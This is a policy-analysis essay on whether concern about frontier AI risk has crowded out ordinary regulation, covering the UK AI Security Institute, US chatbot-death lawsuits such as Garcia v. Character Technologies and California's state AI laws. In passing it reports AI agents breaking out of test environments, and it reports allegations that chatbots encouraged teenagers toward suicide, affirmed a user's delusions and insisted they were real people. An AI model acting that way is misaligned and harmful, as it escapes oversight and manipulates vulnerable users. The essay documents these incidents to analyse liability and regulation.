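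Critics would have a much stronger case if they could show that the Treasury gave the institute money it would otherwise have given to regulators, or that specialists left regulators to work there. The parliamentary committees' complaints contain no such evidence. Defenders also lack the figures they need on how much regulators spend on AI from their general budgets and whether that spending has kept up with their work. In February 2026, two years after the £10 million, the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told Parliament that resources were the greatest hurdle. This suggests the regulator responsible for discrimination is short of money, whatever the cause.

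### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse; discrimination was not among them. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, so AISI's work extends beyond speculative catastrophes.

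The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the change on different grounds. It pointed to AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI, and warned that these models have security weaknesses. This gives some support to Osborne's complaint that governments treat AI firms as security actors. But ministers can treat AI as a national security matter without thinking of it as a species, as they do with encryption.

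AISI has no power to compel anyone. Developers let it test their models voluntarily, and a minister told the Lords that it was one of a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which implies about $80 million for AISI. In September 2026, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that they had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting.

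### Do the regulators use the institute's expertise?

Regulators have meanwhile used their existing powers. In February 2024 the ICO used data protection law to order Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to record employees' attendance. In 2026 the FCA called on large technology companies to do more against investment fraud that uses AI, according to a September briefing by the law firm TLT (2026). The same briefing covers a government consultation on software that monitors workers and a legal statement on how English liability law applies to AI. All four deal with the kind of present harm that worried the letter's signatories, and none required a general AI law.

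Regulators have also taken up frontier risk. The FCA reviewed how financial firms are preparing for frontier models that can find security holes. It found that the benefits depended less on the choice of model than on the firm's governance and human oversight, according to TLT's October briefing (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England warned of risks from frontier AI in November, and that its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation in testing new models.

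Defenders of the British arrangement argue that AISI has built technical skill that every regulator can draw on. A central laboratory could save 13 regulators from each hiring people to test language models. The best evidence concerns cyber security. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said that AISI would provide evidence and expertise as the government considers clearer or stronger protections against autonomous AI in its cyber-security rules.

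That is a promise of help in AISI's own specialty. The FCA's review and the Bank's warning show that regulators are working on similar risks, but not whether they relied on AISI. There is even less evidence that AISI helps with discrimination or privacy. The equality commission, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom all told Parliament in February 2026 that the current approach could fall behind without more coordination and resources. I would expect them to sound less worried if they were already getting useful help from AISI.

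Regulators would need more legal powers as well as expertise. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that they lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block a dangerous one. AISI could teach the equality commission how to test a hiring program, but the commission still could not require a test before employers started using the program.

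### The bill that did not come

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of frontier models. In March 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the government was "clear in its ambition" to introduce legislation on the most powerful systems. But when an MP asked in July whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords much the same answer in October.

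These answers are the opposite of what the crowding-out claim predicts. When asked about powers over frontier AI, ministers cited ordinary regulation as a reason not to promise any.

By December 2025 MPs knew that no AI bill would come in that session, which one of them called "profoundly disappointing" in a debate (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The MP complained that Parliament had left deepfake pornography out of the Online Safety Act in 2023 and was only now dealing with it. The MP also asked for protection from both immediate and long-term harms.

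The government also listed no frontier bill or general AI bill in its update of 7 September 2026. Narayan described the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, but the only bill he named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require critical services such as hospitals and energy companies to manage cyber threats, including those that involve AI. So when frontier models behaved alarmingly, ministers responded partly by pointing to a bill for particular sectors.

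A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. For example, if a small charity buys a hiring program that turns out to reject disabled applicants, the charity may have to answer for the discrimination, even though it couldn't have inspected the program and the developer could have fixed it. The ICO, however, told the committee that the problems AI poses for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

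### Displacement or a common cause

Britain has neither a general AI law nor a law on frontier models, which suggests that something held back both. If concern about frontier models had displaced general law, Britain should at least have a frontier law by now. The most likely cause is the government's wish for growth. In 2023 a Conservative government refused to legislate so as not to stifle innovation. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a Labour minister mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill", according to the Lords proceedings in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights also says the government has concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps on some risks, especially to national security.

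A promised frontier AI bill could still delay a general one for years, even if it never became law, because a government may be reluctant to find parliamentary time for both. Evidence for this would have to come from the government's internal planning, such as a record of officials rejecting a general bill because a frontier bill was on the way.

The growth explanation fits the lack of legislation better than it fits the spending. Ministers who wanted to avoid burdening business could have given regulators more staff without passing new rules, but most of the money they announced went to security. That pattern is consistent with crowding out, but also with the simpler explanation that governments find it easier to spend on national security than on enforcement against businesses, whatever anyone calls AI.

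By late 2026 the two concerns were becoming hard to separate in Parliament. The human rights committee's proposed prohibitions extend to developing very powerful systems such as superintelligence, with the details left to public consultation. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started from frontier risk and arrived at some of the same remedies. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of power to halt an unsafe release and inadequate liability and redress. The committee wants a bill in the next session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

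Committees can only recommend, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has so far mostly emphasised frontier risk. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office in July. After a cyber-attack on the work and pensions ministry and a warning from AISI, he told MPs on 30 November that he wanted a G20 agreement on keeping AI under human control. His government has yet to choose between the committees' proposals. If it brings in the powers over frontier models and drops liability and redress to make room for them, that will be much better evidence of crowding out than there has been in Britain so far.

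## Chatbot death lawsuits: is the system a product?

Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have sued the chatbots' makers, so American judges must now decide who pays when an AI system harms someone, a question British ministers can put off. These lawsuits give a company a strong reason to blame its AI, which makes them a good test of the blame channel.

### A mother's case in Florida

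Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he took his own life in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the company knew its app's design was dangerous, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*.

The app offers chatbots that play fictional figures, celebrities and professionals. Sewell downloaded it in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters from Game of Thrones, felt he had fallen in love with one of them, and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents saw him withdraw and took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and suspected social media. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took these facts from Garcia's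 complaint for her May 2025 ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), and no jury has tested them.

The founders had worked at Google, which refused to release their earlier chatbot in 2021, citing Google's safety and fairness policies. Google employees, quoting the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Garcia used this warning in her complaint, which listed the characters' human manner among the app's defects. She sued partly because the app gave a child the impression that there was a being in the machine, whereas critics worry that this impression will lead people to excuse the maker.

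Conway also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, as the alleged maker of a defective component and for allegedly aiding the start-up. Garcia claimed that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google supplied computing services tailored to the start-up's needs.

### Separating the design from the ideas

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, and Florida allows strict liability claims only for defective products. The Florida Supreme Court adopted that rule in 1976, in a case against the tractor maker Caterpillar. The rule doesn't define "product", but its examples include a car, a water heater and a chair.

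Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. For example, a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son could not sue over the game as a defective product. But software can also cause harm through the way it works. Conway cited a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, who claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed.

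Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and what the characters said about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects, and reasoned that these defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

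If the user had instead been an adult who passed an age check, switched off a working content filter and then had the same conversations, his product claim would be much weaker under this approach, because he would mostly be complaining about what the chatbot said.

Human mannerisms are harder to classify. The characters stuttered, wrote "uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. Conway treated programming them this way as a design choice, but a company could call it dialogue, which courts protect in novels and games. The same difficulty will arise when a family complains that a chatbot agreed with everything a delusional user said, because the company trained the model to do this but the user experienced it only as words.

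### Whose speech?

The defendants' other main argument, which would have ended the whole case, relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts have often rejected lawsuits over books, films and games on that ground. Character Technologies claimed that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, not that the chatbot itself had rights.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller defend the rights of young men whom the law barred from buying it. She added in a footnote that the chatbot was not a "person" and so had no protection under the Bill of Rights.

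But Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video game characters and social media without explaining how they were alike. Conway referred to a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett on how social media companies moderate content. Barrett wrote that an algorithm carries out a human choice about what to express if engineers write it to remove posts that support a certain view. She wondered whether any human has made such a choice if the owners let an AI decide what counts as hateful.

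This reasoning makes the autonomy defence risky for AI companies. A company that says nobody chose its chatbot's words weakens its claim that those words are protected expression. Emphasising its engineers' choices instead strengthens its free speech defence but makes it easier for a family to hold the company responsible for those choices.

Free speech advocates disliked the ruling. FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises it. Their argument is reasonable. If listeners have a right to receive speech, it is not obvious why that right should depend on who or what produced it. Conway herself cited Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment refers to speech, not speakers.

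### Why the case sets little precedent

When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, so the rest of the case could go ahead. Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that the app was defective and caused her son's death.

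Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says it remained open whether the chatbot was a product. That understates her ruling, since she held that the app was a product for the design claims. But she put off deciding the speech question. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and no appeal court reviewed it. FIRE notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

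The parties then reached a settlement "in principle" in January 2026, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News, and did not immediately publish the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. A settlement gives later judges no findings to rely on. The companies may have settled because they expected to lose, or they may have wanted to avoid publicity and keep internal documents out of court.

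### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, the Californian teenager, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI can cite those messages urging him to seek help as proof that its safeguards worked, while the parents can ask why a system that detected danger so often kept the conversation going.

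A California judge has since combined the Raine case with similar ones. Five of the eight cases described in the request to combine them involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of lawsuits, then about two dozen, could reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Three more suits followed in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two by adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

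A separate federal lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April 2026 a judge let the lawsuit proceed alongside a state case over his mother's death, without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. As part of the case against OpenAI, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his love had brought it to life and given it a soul, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

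OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In Florida, survivors and victims' families have sued the company over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI answered in October 2026 that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). These families may find it harder than Garcia did to separate design from content, because they say that what the gunman got from ChatGPT was information.

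### Chowdhury's warning under four rules

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, coined the term "moral outsourcing" in 2018 to describe blaming technology for decisions that people make. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, she objects to sentences such as "AI did X" because they hide the people who built something faulty. In August 2026 she argued that legal personhood would turn this habit of speech into a legal strategy. If the law treated AI as a being, she wrote, many victims could no longer sue over a faulty product, and a lab could say that its AI "employee" had gone rogue. One of her examples was Sewell's death.

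A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) shares her concern, calling the danger "responsibility laundering", and the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* also lists protection from liability among the likely effects of AI personhood. Some supporters of personhood expect a similar result but welcome it. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* describes their argument that AI systems could "absorb liability" for acts no human directly intended.

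Garcia's allegations would lead to different disputes depending on how the law treats the chatbot:

| Rule | What the family must prove | The company's best reply | Does it help to say the AI acted alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A design defect caused the death | The harm came from words, or from other causes | Hardly, since a maker is liable for defects even if it was careful |
| Service | The company's carelessness caused the death | It took reasonable precautions | Only as an argument that it could not have foreseen the harm |
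| Legal person | The chatbot did wrong and the company must pay for it, or the company was itself careless | The chatbot acted outside its role | Possibly |
| California's AB 316, added to product or service law | The same as for a product or service | Other causes, lack of foresight, or someone else's fault | No, the law bars this defence |

If Conway had classed the app as a service, Garcia would have lost her strict liability claims, but not her whole case. Conway let the negligence claim proceed because, on the facts alleged, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. She also allowed a claim under Florida's consumer law that the company had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people. Neither claim depends on the app being a product. Without strict liability, though, Garcia would have needed more evidence of what the company knew, and that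 evidence is usually in the company's own files.

If the chatbot were a legal person, Chowdhury's comparison with an employee would matter. American employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs, but usually not for what they do purely for their own ends. Sewell's chatbot was talking to users in character, as the company had built it to do, so the company would struggle to argue that the chatbot was acting for its own ends. Garcia could also accuse the company of careless supervision, as she could if it had employed someone it knew to be dangerous. Personhood would make her case harder, especially if it ended her product claims, but it would not automatically free the company from liability.

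Current law offers little support for AI personhood. Besides Conway's footnote, American appeal courts have held that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had denied responsibility, and the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". However, *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, points out that American law has never had a single definition of a person, so legislators could still create a new kind of legal person.

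Calling AI a creature without making it a legal person might increase a company's liability. American law generally makes the keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, pay for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful. If a judge took Clark's phrase "real and mysterious creature" literally, the closest rule would be this one, which is stricter than negligence.

Chowdhury's argument is stronger outside formal doctrine. Jurors in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues blamed AI systems that had no legal personality, and some then shifted that blame to the victim. A company can also cite a model's autonomy to argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, even if the law treats the model only as software.

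### What AB 316 stops

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, linked it to chatbots that had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)). The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none (LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025)).

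Under the act, a family still has to prove its case, and the company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm O'Melveny therefore overstates the act's effect when it writes that the act ensures defendants are held responsible for harm caused by their AI. In late amendments, senators clarified how the act affects other defences and evidence, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025). The act would not affect OpenAI's main reply to the Raines, that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death.

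Personhood also matters to the exception for fault, under which a company may point to the fault of "any other person or entity". A chatbot that the law treats as software is neither, but if legislators made it a legal person, a company might argue that the exception covers the chatbot too. Judges would then have to reconcile the exception with the main rule.

It is unclear how often companies would have used the defence. Baker Botts, another law firm, says some AI developers had tried it, but the defendants in Garcia and Raine mainly argued other points. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, after Adam's death, so a court may have to decide whether it applies to his parents' case.

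### Rules for products that imitate people

In October 2025 California also adopted SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring at-risk users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

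Under SB 243, someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each missed reminder separately, an injured teenager could recover $40,000 for 40 of them, even if the harm was hard to quantify. General liability law often leaves families to argue about what a careful company would have done. SB 243 helps by specifying some of those precautions in advance.

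Garcia also took her complaint to the US Senate, where she objected, among other things, to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). The following month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. As introduced, it would make companies verify users' ages, ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human. It would also punish companies that knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct, or that offer chatbots which encourage suicide. Blumenthal sponsored this product rule while also believing that superhuman AI might be near.

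Both measures, like Harari's proposed ban on bots that pose as people, address the danger that users will mistake a product for a person.

### Does AI need its own liability law?

Opponents of AI-specific liability can cite Garcia as their best example. Judge Conway let the case proceed without an AI statute by considering how existing rules on defective products, negligence and deception applied to a new kind of app. Judges can keep refining these rules as cases arrive, whereas a statute may rely on a definition of AI that soon becomes outdated. A special law also gives companies a chance to lobby for immunity.

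This argument works best for a death or physical injury that a family can trace to a specific design choice, and is weaker for psychological harm. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed its platform to be addictive, because New York law requires physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq. A user who says that ChatGPT made her psychotic might face the same obstacle in New York. Courts also disagree about whether online platforms are products, so two families with the same evidence could get different results in different states.

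Small changes could fix some of these problems without a separate liability system for AI. Legislators could state that software is a product, as the EU has done, or allow product claims for serious psychiatric illness. AB 316 is one such change, since it removes only one defence. None of these changes would make lawsuits faster. Garcia's lawsuit began eight months after her son died and took another 15 months to reach a settlement, whereas rules such as SB 243 can apply before anyone is hurt.

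So far, these cases give critics little evidence for the blame channel. With large sums at stake, the defendants in Garcia and Raine relied mainly on arguments about free speech, the difference between products and services, and causation. None of these arguments requires a chatbot to be a new kind of being. Ordinary law also advanced while talk of AI as a species was common. A year after Suleyman's talk, Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of the design claims, and AB 316 passed the Assembly unopposed a month before Clark published his creature essay. The law might have advanced faster without such talk, but there is no sign in the court records that it hindered these families' cases. A ruling in San Francisco that OpenAI could not have foreseen its model's behaviour would be much stronger evidence for the critics.

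## State laws in the United States: California, Colorado and Utah

Within a few weeks in autumn 2025, California adopted a bar on the defence that an AI acted autonomously, rules for companion chatbots and its first frontier-AI law. American state legislatures often consider product rules and catastrophic-risk laws in the same session, and many sit for only part of the year. If work on catastrophic risk uses up lawmakers' time, consumer and anti-discrimination bills should do worst in the states that do the most of it.

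### How many state AI laws concern frontier models

Very few state AI laws specifically target frontier AI. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 136 AI-related laws that states enacted by 21 November 2025, out of 1,136 bills. Almost half of the laws, 65, deal with deepfakes. Only 26 place duties on private companies that build or use AI, and of those only California's SB 53 is a frontier-AI law. New York's RAISE Act became the second frontier-AI law at the end of the year.

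Trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues) counted 159 in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* leaves out most laws that don't affect private developers or users of AI, and finds only 27 state laws in three years. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws that year by 1 July. None was a full frontier-AI law, though Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at frontier developers.

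| Count | Period | AI laws | Frontier-AI laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, all AI-related laws, plus RAISE | 2025 | 137 | 2 | 1.5% |
| MultiState, laws with duties for private companies, plus RAISE | 2025 | 27 | 2 | 7% |
| Brennen and colleagues | 2025 | 159 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | 27 | 2 | 7% |
| Brennen | January to June 2026 | 109 | 0 | 0% |

Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These three laws are about 1% of the roughly 270 AI laws enacted since the start of 2025.

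Such counts give a minor change to a criminal statute the same weight as SB 53, which MultiState calls the most high-profile AI legislation of its year. Introduced bills are a slightly better guide to legislators' effort. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, sorted 210 bills from 42 states that could affect private companies. Frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9% of the entries, and "AI safety", a category that may include some bills on catastrophe, for another 5.4%. High-risk automated decisions accounted for 11.7% and employment for 9.6%. These figures show that catastrophe has not taken over the agenda, but they can't show whether a particular frontier bill delayed a particular consumer bill, because one contested bill can occupy a committee for longer than twenty uncontroversial ones.

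Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports by 18 state AI committees and found that they stressed benefits over risks, which they discussed only briefly. Leach found similar enthusiasm in US Senate hearings. If something is crowding present harms out of the state reports, it is more likely to be the promise of economic benefits than fear of an alien mind.

### SB 1047 and the flood argument

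State Senator Scott Wiener took SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier-AI law, through the legislature in 2024. It initially covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, or at least $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, including a way to shut the model down, to reduce the risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused more than $500 million in damage, or similar damage by a model acting with little human oversight.

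Members of Congress complained to Wiener that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. The law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) responded in The Nation with *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. He agreed that government should address those risks too, but pointed out that California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them for that purpose. He compared the complaint to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods.

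Lessig's comparison is a good answer to the complaint that SB 1047 left things out, but not to a complaint about scarcity, because a state with one team of engineers may have to choose between firebreaks and flood walls. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the scarcity complaint, calling talk of existential risk "a play to take all the air out of the room". Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* quotes her and replies that AI companies opposed SB 1047 almost unanimously. The best case it offers for her view is that the bill used up political capital, but it notes that many opponents of SB 1047 spoke favourably of bills on immediate harms.

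The companies opposed this bill, though they might still have liked the talk of powerful AI that led to it.

SB 1047 also depended on ordinary law more than its critics suggested. Lessig described it as partly codifying the duty of reasonable care that tort law already imposes. Late amendments brought the bill closer to that model by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropping a proposed new agency. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

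Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and said this could give the public a false sense of security. A supporter of sectoral regulation could make the same objection. However, the legislature had already passed the bill, so the veto did not free up lawmakers' time for other work.

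### What California passed and rejected in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, as Mondaq explains, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which partly addresses the problem of systems that a company never sells. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so SB 53 is a fairly mild law.

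Newsom's other decisions on AI bills that autumn included these:

| Bill | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Plans and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Signed |
| AB 316 | Bar on the autonomy defence | Signed |
| SB 243 | Safeguards for companion chatbots | Signed |
| AB 489 | Ban on AI that falsely implies it holds a health-care licence | Signed |
| AB 325 | Limits on pricing software that competitors share | Signed |
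| AB 578 | Access to a human for customers of food delivery platforms | Signed |
| AB 621 | Liability for services that knowingly or recklessly help deepfake pornography sites operate | Signed |
| AB 1064 | Limits on companion chatbots for children | Vetoed, because it might amount to banning children from using conversational AI |
| SB 7 | Notice and human review when employers use software to manage or dismiss workers | Vetoed, because the notice duties would cover even harmless tools |

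Of the items in this list, the two vetoes best support the critics. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic AI risks and, within weeks, rejected one bill to protect children and another to protect workers. But both bills had already passed the legislature, so lawmakers had found time for them. Newsom said the bills were too broad, and neither of his reasons concerned frontier AI. He may have had other reasons, and technology companies had an obvious interest in both vetoes, but if they swayed him, the cause was lobbying.

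Workers and children also got some of this protection by other routes. That same October, California's privacy agency greatly expanded its rules on automated decisions in areas including employment, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Supporters of AB 1064 turned it into a ballot initiative, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* describes that law and another, signed the same month, against addictive social media features for users under 16.

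A shortage of lawmakers' time would mostly harm bills that never reach a governor. This kind of crowding out is hard to detect because many bills die in committee without anyone recording why. Comparing states helps a little. Dozens of bills in 2025 proposed broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, and all of them failed, according to Brennen and colleagues. Frontier bills were so rare that year that many of these failures probably happened in legislatures with no frontier bill to consider, where something else must have stopped them.

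### Do lawmakers pass disaster bills and neglect everyday harm?

An October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review argues that lawmakers pass industry-backed bills on AI disasters while neglecting everyday harms. This argument is close to the crowding-out claim, and both of its assertions can be checked against the states' legislative records.

Industry support for frontier AI bills has grown since 2024, when the companies fought SB 1047. According to Engine, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier bill in 2026, although it had opposed similar bills before and this one goes further than the laws in California and New York by requiring outside audits from 2028. OpenAI described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two Californian bills on auditing AI, SB 813 and AB 1405.

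An audit can serve either kind of law, depending on what the auditor has to check. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon does little to protect a teenager who uses a companion chatbot, whereas California's new children's law requires auditors to consider young users specifically. It also matters whether passing an audit protects the developer in court. An early version of SB 813 would have let developers use certification by an approved body as a defence in injury lawsuits. A law like that would directly weaken product liability, even if lawmakers had time for both subjects.

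The number of new state laws doesn't fit the charge that ordinary regulation is being neglected. In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14, in six states under Democratic control and eight under Republican control. Brennen also counted at least six new laws that restrict health insurers' use of AI, and found limits on AI-assisted pricing in Democratic Connecticut and Republican Nebraska. Frontier models are only one of the six fields into which Alston & Bird divides most state AI regulation. The others are automated decisions, companion chatbots, surveillance pricing, deepfakes and the use of AI in licensed professions.

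Some of the laws against everyday harm are weaker than they look, though. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes how Cynthia Montoya asked Colorado legislators to make chatbots safer for children. Her 13-year-old daughter Juliana had died by suicide in 2023 after chatbots drew her into sexual conversations. The article also reports that technology companies played a large part in drafting many of the states' chatbot bills. Some of the bills that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots, so a state can have a chatbot law that doesn't cover the chatbots most children use.

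NPR's findings support the complaint that people get too little protection from everyday harms, but they also undermine the contrast between bills on those harms and bills on disasters, because the industry shapes both. If a company can get its chatbot exempted from a child-safety law, it can avoid that law without shifting attention to human extinction.

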